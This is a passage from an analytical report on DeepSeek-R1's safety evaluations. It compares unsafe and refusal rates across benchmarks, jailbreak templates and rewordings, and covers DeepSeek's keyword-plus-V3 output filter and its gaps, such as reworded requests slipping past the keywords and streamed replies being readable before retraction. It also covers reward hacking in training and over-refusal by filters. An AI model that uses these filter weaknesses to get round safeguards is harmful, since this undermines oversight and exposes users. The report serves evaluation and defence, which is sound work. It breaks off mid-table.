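Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom, whose test found no harmful replies from R1, gave the full 671-billion-parameter model about 460 risky questions in Chinese. R1 refused 67.6% of them and V3 refused 59.8%. The best of the Chinese models tested for comparison, Qwen1.5-32B, refused 77.7%.

R1 therefore answered about a third of the questions, and the judges did not count any of those answers as harmful. Two details suggest that the questions were mild or the standard lenient, though R1 may also have answered carefully. Every model in the comparison, including several small ones from 2023, had a harm rate below 2%, so the test could hardly have separated a safe model from an unsafe one. The paper also prints an exchange that it describes as R1 suggesting ways to achieve age discrimination through company culture, even though R1's harm rate is 0%.

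R1's refusal rate varied widely by subject. It refused 94.0% of the questions that the benchmark classes as violating values, a category that includes extremism and threats to national unity, but only 32.0% of those about discrimination. The paper does not say whose servers ran the model, so DeepSeek's risk control system may have produced some of the refusals.

### Why the rates differ

The table shows the results of all these tests, none of which used an attack program. The HELM rates are approximate because they are one minus the published score.

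| Test | R1 version | Requests | Judge | Unsafe rate for R1 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrieta and colleagues | Distilled, 70B | 1,260 in six styles | GPT-3.5, then people | 12.0% | o3-mini beta with filter 1.2% |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | R1 | 200 from HarmBench | Llama Guard | 30.0% | V3 18.0%, Gemma 2 9B 0.5% |
| HELM HarmBench, from Future of Life Institute | R1 | 400 from HarmBench | HELM's classifier | 53% | Grok-4 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 35%, GPT-5 2% |
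| HELM SimpleSafetyTests, from Future of Life Institute | R1 | 100 blunt requests | HELM's classifier | 2% | Grok-4 8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 3%, GPT-5 0% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | 120 new requests | StrongREJECT rubric | 30.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 26.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 5.8%, gpt-oss-120b 1.7–2.5% |
| Zhou, Liu and colleagues, AIR-Bench | R1 | 5,694 | GPT-4o | 48.4% | V3 61.2%, o3-mini 29.9% |
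| Zhou, Liu and colleagues, cyberattacks | R1 | 377 | GPT-4o | 92.6% | V3 85.4%, o3-mini 19.1% |
| Zhou, Liu and colleagues, code interpreter | R1 | 500 tasks | GPT-4o | 50.4% | V3 17.8%, o3-mini 4.6% |
| Zhou, Liu and colleagues, phishing | R1 | 200 conversations | GPT-4o | 100% | V3 100%, o3-mini 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1, 671B | About 460 in Chinese | Harm rate of CHiSafetyBench | 0% | V3 0.4% |

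The choice of requests seems to matter most. In HELM, R1's unsafe rate was about 2% on one set of direct requests and about 53% on another. In *Thoughtology*, the rate varied from 5.3% for harassment to 58.8% for misinformation. A single figure for R1's compliance with harmful requests therefore means little without a description of the requests.

The rate of unsafe replies varied more between tests than between model versions. The distilled 70B model gave unsafe replies to 12.0% of the requests in the ASTRAL test and 54.0% of those in AIR-Bench, a gap of 42 points for nominally the same model. On AIR-Bench, the distilled model and full-size R1 differed by only about 6 points. The two tests used different requests and different judges, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. A judge that counts any helpful information as unsafe will find more unsafe replies than one that counts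 only specific and convincing help.

R1's overall rate was 30.0% in both *Thoughtology* and the FlagEval test, but its rates within categories differed widely. For cybercrime, the rate was 42.5% in *Thoughtology* and 75.0% in the FlagEval test, and for misinformation it was 58.8% and 35.0%. Some of this difference is chance, because the FlagEval test had only 20 requests per category.

Grading the reasoning trace makes R1 look worse, but not by enough to explain the spread in results. Zhou, Liu and colleagues judged the trace and the final answer separately. On AIR-Bench, 51.5% of R1's traces were unsafe, 3 points more than the share of unsafe answers. The difference was also about 3 points on the cyberattack requests and about 11 on the code interpreter tasks. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench test, the difference was 23 points.

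HELM's figures may depend on this choice too. File listings from Stanford CRFM (2025), the centre that runs HELM, include a February 2025 SimpleSafetyTests run labelled as having R1's reasoning hidden. Another listing from Stanford CRFM (2025) has a run on harmless prompts without that label. The Institute's table lists one score for each test but not the setting used.

Results also differ on whether R1 is less safe than V3. R1 did worse than V3 in *Thoughtology* and in the cybersecurity tests, but better on AIR-Bench and slightly better in Chinese. FlagEval found almost no difference between later versions of the two models. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) concluded that R1 was riskier than V3, but also that DeepSeek's models handled direct harmful requests robustly and became unreliable under jailbreaks. *SafeChain* (2025), which tested reasoning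 models on two other sets of prompts, found that long reasoning does not necessarily make a model safer. These comparisons do not consistently show that reasoning training weakened R1's refusals generally.

### The same request in different words

No published study appears to have tested simple rewording directly by sending R1 or a later open-weight reasoning model the same request in several styles or tones. DeepSeek's own test in 50 languages covers only translation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues print one prompt in imitation Scots, so their set evidently includes some reworded requests, but they do not report results by wording. The claim that simple rewordings are enough to get past R1's refusals therefore rests on indirect evidence.

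The best of that evidence concerns V3. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared four rewordings of each of 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar public set. They sent the same texts to V3 and four closed models from OpenAI and Google, all through APIs at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies, and its verdicts agreed closely with a human reader's on a sample of 185.

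| Form of the request | Unsafe rate for DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Original English | 18.9% |
| Paraphrase | 13.8% |
| Chinese translation | 20.0% |
| Mixed Chinese and English | 19.2% |
| Indirect or hypothetical question | 6.8% |
| Unsafe in at least one of the five forms | 25.1% |

No rewording made V3 much less safe overall, and two made it safer. Across all five models, 6 of the 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original showed a statistically significant difference. Only one of these was an increase in unsafe responses, for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese. The low rate of unsafe responses to indirect questions is partly an artefact, because the rewriting sometimes turned a harmful request into an abstract one. The judge found that only 82.4% of the indirect questions kept the original intent.

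Results for individual requests varied more across wordings than the averages did. V3 answered 6.2% of the requests safely in the original wording but unsafely in at least one other, and for the other models this share ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. When V3 and GPT-4o-mini received the original wording five times, their answers never changed from safe to unsafe, so the changes came from the wording, not chance. A user who tried all five wordings would have got harmful answers from V3 to about a quarter of the requests, compared with about a fifth using the original wording alone.

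Rewording also caused unnecessary refusals. For 18.0% of 250 harmless prompts, V3 answered the original but refused at least one reworded version. The wording seems to affect whether a model answers or refuses borderline requests, which is different from breaking down its safety training.

These results may not apply to R1 because, although the two models share a base, R1 had further training and reasons before it answers. The study also used no slang, misspellings or changes of tone, and three of its four rewordings relied on the same Chinese translation tool. In the ASTRAL test, the distilled R1 gave fewer unsafe replies to requests that used slang and dialects, which fits the finding that an unusual style does not necessarily make an unsafe reply more likely. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* found a considerable difference between Chinese and English, so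 language may matter more than style. None of this evidence suggests that rewording alone would bring R1's unsafe rate on a broad set of requests close to the 100% rate in Cisco's attack.

A paired test on R1 would also have to deal with more randomness than the V3 study did. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled repeated replies to the same prompts from two small distilled versions of R1 and scored their harmfulness from 0 to 1. For a typical prompt, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23. This fell by about half when the researchers also kept the reasoning trace fixed, so much of the variation arises while the model is reasoning. A tester who sent each wording to R1 only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

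## The same model with and without a filter

Several of R1's testers did not say whether a filter was running, so their results may mix the model's trained refusals with a filter's blocks. DeepSeek controls both, so it could separate them by testing R1 on the same requests with its risk control system off and on. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe replies to 25.2% of direct questions and 85.9% of questions with a jailbreak attached. With the filter, the rates were 8.5% for direct questions and 4.3% for jailbreaks.

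These results were not public when Cisco and the other security companies published their attack tests. The first version of the R1 paper, from January 2025, had no safety report. DeepSeek published one in September 2025, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team added safety details in response to reviewers' comments. A later revision of the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, includes the same report.

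### How DeepSeek's filter works

After each round of conversation, a program compares the user's message with a list of keywords that are common in dangerous or ethically sensitive requests. If it finds a match, the system sends the message and R1's reply to DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model, along with eleven safety standards on matters such as illegal activity and discrimination. V3 writes a short analysis and lists the standards that the reply violates, if any. The system uses this result to decide whether to retract the reply.

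The keyword check saves computing power because V3 reviews only the flagged conversations. But V3 never reviews an unsafe reply to a message that contains none of the keywords. DeepSeek published its instructions to V3 but not the keyword list, so outsiders cannot tell how easily a reworded request would avoid the keywords.

The first of the eleven standards requires V3 to look for signs that the user has manipulated R1, for instance through a jailbreak or role-play, and to count unsafe content as a violation even if the reply includes a disclaimer.

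The review happens after R1 has replied. If an app displays the reply while R1 is still writing it, the user may be able to read or copy some of it before the system retracts it. DeepSeek's tests count a blocked reply as a rejection regardless of what the user might have seen.

### Direct questions

DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. The questions fall into four groups: discrimination, illegal activity, harmful behaviour and ethics. GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, unsafe or rejected. A safe reply answers the question but acknowledges the ethical risks and offers suitable cautions. DeepSeek checked a sample of the labels and found that more than 95% agreed with human assessments.

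The table shows the results for these questions asked directly and with jailbreak templates. The figures for other companies' models include the effect of any filter their providers run.

| Model | Direct: unsafe | Direct: rejected | Jailbreak: unsafe | Jailbreak: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, bare | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1, filtered | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3, bare | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
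| V3, filtered | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

On direct questions, the percentages correspond to 282 unsafe replies from bare R1 and 95 from filtered R1, a drop of 187. Rejections rose by 243, from 63 to 306, so on balance about 56 of the additional rejections replaced replies that the judge would have called safe. All of these questions were about sensitive subjects. DeepSeek does not report how often the filter blocks ordinary conversations, which would be a better measure of how much it inconveniences users.

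The filter worked best on questions about illegal activity, where it cut R1's unsafe rate from 28.9% to 6.6%. For discrimination, the rate fell only from 19.7% to 9.1%, perhaps because a biased question is less likely to contain a telltale word than one about drugs or weapons. Without the filter, R1 had the highest unsafe rate of any model on questions about illegal activity, though DeepSeek's statement that R1 handles them exceptionally well may fairly describe the filtered service.

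R1 without a filter did about as well overall as GPT-4o. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance. Filtered R1 did about as well as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had many more rejections than Claude and about half as many as o1.

### Jailbreak templates

For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek took ready-made templates at random from a collection of 2,232 and attached them to the same questions. This is a weaker attack than Cisco's automated search. DeepSeek also changed the judge's instructions to focus on signs of manipulation, so part of the increase in unsafe replies could come from stricter judging, although this would apply to every model in the test.

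Adding a jailbreak to the questions raised bare R1's unsafe rate by 60.7 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for bare V3 and between 3.1 and 15.9 for the other companies' models. R1 was also the only model that rejected fewer questions with the jailbreak than without it. DeepSeek's main text describes R1's inherent safety as comparable to GPT-4o's. The results on direct questions support that description, but with the jailbreak, bare R1's unsafe rate was almost three times GPT-4o's.

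The filter removed most of this difference. About a third of R1's unsafe replies got through it on direct questions (8.5% out of 25.2%), but only about a twentieth did when the questions used templates. V3 shows the same pattern. The templates probably contain words on the keyword list, and V3 has instructions to look for manipulation.

Filtered R1 rejected 87.3% of the questions and filtered V3 only 46.5%, so the filter did not simply block every message that contained a jailbreak. Its keyword check covers only the user's message and should have flagged similar numbers of messages for both models. Most of the difference must come from the filter's review of the replies, because V3 had given fewer unsafe ones.

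When V3 answered these questions, 36.4% of its replies were unsafe. When it reviewed its own replies as part of the filter, the unsafe share fell to 2.3%. A model misled by a jailbreak can apparently still recognise its reply as unsafe when it is asked to assess the exchange.

The 4.3% for filtered R1 probably understates how often a determined attacker would succeed. The templates were fixed, so nobody adjusted them after seeing what the filter blocked. DeepSeek also wrote the questions, the filter's standards and the judge's instructions, so the judge may miss the same harmful replies as the filter and count them as safe. FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always succeeded and, according to Pelrine, required only API access. The model was newer and the attack was different, but the result suggests that serving a DeepSeek model through an API does not guarantee effective protection.

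### Why the effects do not add up

Under the jailbreak templates, bare R1's unsafe rate was 73.8 points higher than that of o1 as OpenAI serves it. DeepSeek's filter lowered R1's rate by 81.6 points. Bare R1's rate was 49.5 points higher than that of bare V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model. These last two differences add up to 131.1 points, far more than the 73.8-point gap between bare R1 and o1, so they can't be treated as separate shares of that gap, one due to the missing filter and the other to R1's training.

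The separate effects of changing the model and adding a filter add up to more than their combined effect because better training and a filter prevent many of the same unsafe replies. Replacing bare R1 with filtered V3 lowers the unsafe rate by 83.6 points, from 85.9% to 2.3%. If the operator changes the model first, that lowers the rate by 49.5 points, and the filter lowers it by another 34.1. If the operator adds the filter first, that lowers the rate by 81.6 points, and changing the model lowers it by only 2.0. The reduction credited to the model therefore depends on the order, and averaging 49.5 and 2.0 would be a bookkeeping convention rather than a measurement.

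Another problem with the o1 comparison is that DeepSeek could not test o1 without whatever filter OpenAI uses. o1 rejected 79.8% of the questions that used templates. If the model itself produced all of these rejections, its unsafe rate without a filter would be 12.1%. If a filter produced all of them, and each one replaced an unsafe reply, the rate would be 91.9%, which is worse than R1's. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between. DeepSeek assumes that o1 has strict filtering but offers no direct evidence.

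The same calculation is more informative for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rejected fewer questions. Even if a filter produced every rejection and each one replaced an unsafe reply, bare Claude's unsafe rate under the templates would be 48.1% (26.2% plus 21.9%), 37.8 points below bare R1's. On direct questions, bare Claude's rate would be at most 14.3%, compared with 25.2% for R1. These figures assume that a filter can only block replies, not improve them, and that the judge classed blocked replies as rejections. If so, a substantial part of Claude's advantage over R1 must come from the model itself.

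DeepSeek says open models face more serious jailbreak problems because they lack a filter when people run them locally. The results for Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, do not fit this explanation well. Its unsafe rate under the templates was 29.7%, close to those of GPT-4o and Claude. DeepSeek does not say whether it tested Qwen2.5 with a filter, but by the same calculation the model's rate without one would be at most 54.9%, still much lower than R1's without a filter.

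The comparison between R1 and V3 holds the base model constant, but it does not isolate the effect of learning to reason, because DeepSeek gave the two models different further training, which for R1 included safety rewards. Their unsafe rates differed mainly under attack, by 49.5 points with the templates compared with 7.6 points on direct questions.

R1's visible reasoning may also account for some of the 49.5 points. DeepSeek does not say whether the judge in this test was given R1's reasoning trace. If it was, it may have marked some replies unsafe because of the trace even though the final answer was safe. V3 writes no trace, so this could not have affected its score.

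### HarmBench and copyright

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench with and without its filter. The scores below are the percentages of replies that counted as safe.

| Model | Bare | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| R1, trace and answer graded | 35.0% | 89.3% |
| R1, trace hidden | 58.0% | 96.3% |
| V3 | 67.0% | 96.0% |
| o1 | Not measured | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not measured | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Not measured | 83.0% |
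| GPT-4o | Not measured | 72.7% |

As in the in-house test, the right-hand column includes any filter that the other companies run. With the trace hidden, bare R1 scored lower than every other model in the table, and filtered R1 scored highest. DeepSeek counted blocked requests as safe replies here, so a filter could score 100% by blocking everything. Filtered R1's score shows that very little harmful material got past the filter, but not how many useful answers the filter blocked.

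Filtered R1 scored 7 points lower when the judge also graded the trace, so some unsafe traces got past the filter even though the final answers were safe. The instructions to V3 have one space for the model's reply, and DeepSeek does not say whether that includes the trace.

DeepSeek also reports that R1 averages 95.0% across six public benchmarks with the filter and 85.9% without it. HarmBench is the only one of the six with separate scores with and without the filter. It accounts for the whole difference between the averages, so they don't show how the filter affects the other five benchmarks.

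DeepSeek attributes unfiltered R1's low HarmBench score to copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark's 400 text items. If DeepSeek used all 400 items and R1 failed every copyright request, at least 53% of R1's replies to the other requests were unsafe with the reasoning trace included, and at least 23% with it hidden.

However, DeepSeek does not say which items it used. All ten scores in its table correspond to a whole number of items out of 300, but not all of them do out of 400. It may have used the 200 standard requests and the 100 copyright requests and left out the requests with a background passage. Copyright requests would then make up a third of the set. If R1 failed all 100 of them, it also gave unsafe replies to 95 of the other 200 requests (47.5%) with the trace included, or 26 (13%) with it hidden.

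These are minimum rates, because R1 may have refused some of the copyright requests. In the *Thoughtology* study, R1 gave harmful replies to 30.0% of what were probably the same 200 standard requests. At that rate, standard requests would account for 60 of the 126 unsafe answers in DeepSeek's test with the trace hidden, and copyright requests for the other 66. This suggests that copyright explains about half of those unsafe answers, though the estimate is rough because the two studies used different judges. Copyright explains less of the result with the trace included, where 195 replies were unsafe and at most 100 could involve copyright.

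The filter's success is another reason to doubt that copyright accounts for nearly all the failures. With the trace hidden, the filter reduced unsafe replies from 126 to 11, assuming 300 items. If 100 of the 126 involved copyright, the filter must have blocked at least 89 of those. Yet DeepSeek describes the keywords as terms related to safety and ethics. None of the eleven standards mentions copyright, although one requires replies to comply with the law. The keyword list may still include words such as "lyrics", but if it does not, many of the blocked replies probably had nothing to do with copyright.

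### Fifty languages

DeepSeek used a language model, with some human correction, to translate its in-house questions into 50 languages. It translated the full set for widely used languages and a sample for the others, for a total of 9,330 questions.

The results are scores out of 100, not percentages of safe replies. A safe reply earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe reply none, so a model that refused everything would score 80.

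| Model | Score across 50 languages |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 |
| V3, filtered | 86.5 |
| R1, filtered | 85.9 |
| V3, bare | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 |
| R1, bare | 74.2 |

On the original Chinese and English questions, the same scoring gives about 73.7 for bare R1 and 86.0 for filtered R1, both very close to R1's scores across the 50 languages. On average, then, translation made little difference to R1, with or without the filter. Bare V3 would have scored about 80.8 on the original questions by the same calculation, but it scored more than 5 points lower across the 50 languages, where its lead over R1 almost disappeared.

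An average across 50 languages can hide a very poor score in one. DeepSeek classed a language as high-risk for a model if the model scored below 60 in it. It found no high-risk languages for bare R1 or Claude, one for bare V3 and two for GPT-4o. Bare R1's even scores mean that it was about equally safe across languages, but not that it was especially safe in any of them, since its overall unsafe rate could have been as high as 25.8%.

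### Filters on other companies' models

MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, also graded some models with and without a filter. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, uses single prompts in English. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported its release on 4 December 2024. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B, both from the French company Mistral AI, as "Fair" through the API and "Good" with output moderation, a filter that checks replies.

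The direction of the effect agrees with DeepSeek's results, but the grades are too broad to show its size. Each grade is based on how a model's rate of violating replies compares with that of a reference system, which is itself based on two of the safest small open-weight models. "Fair" means between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate, and "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times. The grade would rise from "Fair" to "Good" whether the model's rate fell from 1.6 to 1.4 times the reference rate or from 2.9 to 0.6 times.

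MLCommons does not say which moderation system it used. It may have been Mistral's own, since a month earlier *Mistral Moderation API* (Mistral AI, 2024) had announced a model that classifies text into nine categories.

In the same table, Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B, with no moderation listed, received "Very Good", the same grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Anthropic's API. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B both received "Good". R1 came out after the benchmark, so it is not in this comparison.

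Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel to the jailbreak results, because it tested a closed model with and without a filter. The filter used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output. Both were trained on examples that language models generated by following a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through, whereas DeepSeek's filter reviews the reply after the round is over.

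The researchers used these classifiers to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet against jailbreaks meant to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, though the paper gives the second figure only as less than 5%. The starting rate is high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that had gotten a harmful reply from a model without safety training.

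These rates are almost identical to R1's 85.9% and 4.3%, but this is a coincidence. DeepSeek used a broad set of questions and ready-made templates, while Anthropic used a narrow set and stronger attacks, including some designed to defeat classifiers. The results show that a strong enough set of jailbreaks can defeat a closed model's trained refusals most of the time, but not that Claude and R1 are equally vulnerable without a filter.

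Sharma and colleagues also mention that Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually ran without such classifiers at the time and relied on its safety training alone, so a closed model does not necessarily have a filter. If Cisco tested Claude this way, the 36% attack success rate reflects the model's training, and a filter on Claude cannot explain why that rate was so much lower than R1's 100%.

The paper also compares training and filters using a random 10% sample of prompts from an earlier bounty programme, in which participants had tried to break the filtered system. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on the safety-trained model. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Safety training seems to have made very little difference on these prompts, which participants had written for a system that already included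 it, often changing the questions to look more innocent. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much training helps with direct requests.

Strong filters can cause many refusals. The version in the bounty programme withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks without anyone getting detailed answers to all ten target questions, but it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The improved version, which produced the 4.4% result, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but running the model with it took 23.7% more compute.

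*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Like DeepSeek's filter, it screens all traffic with a light check, sends only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one, and judges each reply together with the user's message. But its light check is a trained classifier rather than a keyword list, so it does not depend on the user typing a particular word. Anthropic still cautions that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

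## Training experiments on reasoning models and refusal

Bare R1 was far easier to jailbreak than V3. DeepSeek built both on the same base model, so their later training is a likely cause of the difference. DeepSeek trained R1 to give safe replies, but only briefly and near the end of its training. Experiments on smaller models show that training a model to reason can weaken its existing refusals, and that training on 1,000 well-chosen examples can restore them, sometimes with little loss of reasoning ability.

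### How DeepSeek trained R1 to be safe

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to continue text. *DeepSeek-R1* describes four further stages:

1. supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style;
2. reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct answers in maths, coding, science and logic;
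3. supervised training on about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning problems;
4. a second reinforcement-learning stage of 1,700 steps, which added rewards for helpful and safe replies.

DeepSeek trained a separate model to provide the safety reward, using 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. This model scored R1's reasoning trace and final answer together. A second reward model scored the helpfulness of the final answer alone, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

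DeepSeek applied the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps. It says longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. In its example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek reports no similar test of the safety reward, so it is unclear whether safety training had to be so short.

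The 106,000 prompts trained the reward model, not R1 itself. For R1, DeepSeek had 12,000 safety questions, about 7% to 8% of its reinforcement-learning questions, and R1 probably did not see all of them. The first reinforcement-learning stage used 32 questions per step, and DeepSeek kept most settings for the second. At that rate, the last 400 steps covered about 12,800 questions of all kinds. DeepSeek does not give the actual mix, but about 1,000 of these were safety questions if it drew them in proportion to its whole collection, or about 2,000 if it used general questions alone.

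R1 may also have learned some refusals in the third stage, which reused part of V3's supervised data. In describing that data, DeepSeek mentions writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself, but not refusals.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls R1's harmful replies unsurprising because the model "has not undergone extensive safety training". The estimate above supports that description, but a short stage can still change a model substantially. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies, rose from 62.1% to 87.6% during the fourth stage. DeepSeek published scores on about 20 benchmarks after each stage, but none of them tests safety, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the last 400 steps made R1, or whether the previous 1,300 had made it less safe.

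These details show that DeepSeek spent most of its data and training steps on reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that it neglected safety. Developers commonly train for human preferences last, which helps because no later training stage weakens the refusals. DeepSeek also chose to include the reasoning trace in the safety reward, and it ran a filter on its own service. Without the same counts for o1 or Claude, nobody can say whether R1's share of safety training was unusually small.

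### The distilled models had no safety reward

DeepSeek trained its six distilled models only with supervised learning, on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. The reasoning examples came from a version of R1 that had finished only the first reinforcement-learning stage. By this account, the distilled models learned to imitate R1 as it was before training with the safety reward.

The distilled models also rarely refused harmful requests to begin with. Developers usually publish a base model, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version (often labelled "Instruct"), which they have trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. DeepSeek made five of the six distilled models from base models and only the 70-billion-parameter version from an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

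The results on direct requests fit this history. *SafeChain* tested R1 and all six distilled models on StrongREJECT, a set of about 310 harmful requests, and used Llama Guard to judge the replies. Unsafe rates for the distilled models ranged from 80.8% for the smallest to 44.7% for the largest, the 70B model, compared with 15.3% for full-size R1. Size may explain some of the difference, as may DeepSeek's filter if the researchers reached R1 through the company's API. R1 lost its advantage on 250 ready-made jailbreak prompts, where its unsafe rate was 37.2%, compared with 32.8% for the 70B model.

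### Does learning to reason weaken refusals?

A common way to test this is to compare a distilled R1 model with the instruction-tuned model of the same family and size. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *STAR-1*, using the same classifier throughout and switching randomness off. They also retrained the distilled models on their own safety data. The table gives unsafe rates and an average score on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge.

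| Model | Direct requests (StrongREJECT) | Jailbreak prompts (WildJailbreak) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Instruct | 7.7% | 39.6% | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, R1 distilled | 81.8% | 46.8% | 44.2 |
| The same, after STAR-1 | 6.7% | 15.2% | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Instruct | 4.5% | 42.8% | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, R1 distilled | 63.9% | 50.0% | 60.4 |
| The same, after STAR-1 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 57.4 |
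| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct | 1.0% | 26.8% | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R1 distilled | 40.9% | 46.8% | 56.3 |
| The same, after STAR-1 | 0.0% | 7.2% | 55.2 |

The distilled models reason much better than the instruction-tuned ones and refuse direct requests much less often. The refusal gap is smaller for jailbreak prompts, partly because the instruction-tuned models already did badly on them. R1 and V3, by contrast, differed much more under jailbreaks than on direct questions, so the distilled models are a poor guide to what happened to R1.

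Each pair in the table consists of a distilled model that DeepSeek trained and an instruction-tuned model that the original developer trained differently from the same or a closely related base. The distilled models never had the instruction-tuned models' safety training, so this comparison does not show that reasoning training removed refusals.

The 70B model can be compared directly with the model it was trained from, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and here the change was smaller. *SafeChain* compared the two models' replies to 350 selected prompts, some direct and some jailbreaks. GPT-4o judged the original model's reply safer in 45.7% of cases and the distilled model's in 32.3%. These are shares of a filtered set, not unsafe rates. On AIR-Bench's prompts, which involve no designed attack, the distilled model's unsafe rate was about 7 percentage points above the original's 47.1%. Distillation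 seems to have made the model somewhat less safe, though the original was not especially safe.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found a much larger effect. They tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that, by their account, all came from Qwen's 32B Instruct model. Other research groups had trained two of them, s1.1 and LIMO, on small sets of worked solutions. The third was the distilled R1 model. They asked each model 1,000 direct harmful questions and measured its reasoning with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They then trained each model on 1,000 safety examples and tested it again.

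| Model | Before safety training: harmful / GPQA | After 1,000 short refusals | After 1,000 SafeChain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B Instruct | 16.7% / 40.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| LIMO 32B | 29.5% / 49.5% | 1.2% / 34.9% | 30.5% / 41.4% |
| R1 distilled 32B | 50.7% / 55.6% | 6.3% / 40.4% | 42.1% / 54.6% |
| s1.1 32B | 60.4% / 58.6% | 0.8% / 35.4% | 30.8% / 51.5% |

The s1.1 result is the best evidence that reasoning training can weaken refusals. Its harmful rate was more than three times that of the model it came from, even though its developers were trying only to improve its reasoning. One plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that every worked solution ends in an answer, so the training includes many examples of answering and none of refusing.

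The size of the effect is uncertain. One of the researchers' printed examples of a harmful request is for the "f word" in Spanish, so some of the extra harmful replies may have done little harm. The figures for the distilled R1 model are also not a true before-and-after comparison, because DeepSeek lists the model's starting point as the base version of Qwen2.5 32B, not the Instruct version. Huang and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning scores tend to have higher harmful scores, but they base this on only three models.

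The finding also does not transfer directly to full-size R1. Huang and colleagues present their experiment as a simplified version of how DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, but DeepSeek made R1 from V3-Base. R1 therefore did not start with V3's safety training, and could lose only whatever it picked up from V3's data in its third training stage. A direct test would give V3-Base the same safety training with and without reasoning training, but nobody appears to have published one.

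Another experiment suggests that distilled models can refuse but that their reasoning often leads them to answer. When *SafeChain* made the models skip the reasoning trace and answer at once, the unsafe rate on StrongREJECT fell from 63.6% to 0.3% for the 7B model and from 44.7% to 0.3% for the 70B model. Part of this drop occurs because there is no trace to grade. In a separate analysis of traces and answers across the R1 models, *SafeChain* found that 22.4% of replies to StrongREJECT requests had an unsafe trace and a safe answer. But another 36.5% had an unsafe answer, so the missing trace cannot explain the whole drop.

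Forcing the models to reason for longer than usual, however, lowered the 70B model's unsafe rate to 13.1% and the 7B model's slightly, to 57.8%. A longer trace may give a model more chances to reconsider. The length of the reasoning seems to matter less than what the model has learned to do while reasoning.

### Restoring refusals with a small amount of data

Four research groups retrained distilled R1 models on safety examples in early 2025. The table shows one model from each experiment, with the amount of safety data and the scores before and after retraining. All the requests are direct. The reasoning tests differ between experiments, so the last column shows only the change in each model's reasoning score.

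| Safety data | Examples | Distilled model | Unsafe replies | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeChain* | 40,000 | 8B | 53.4% → 37.7% | Coding: 40.4 → 40.5 |
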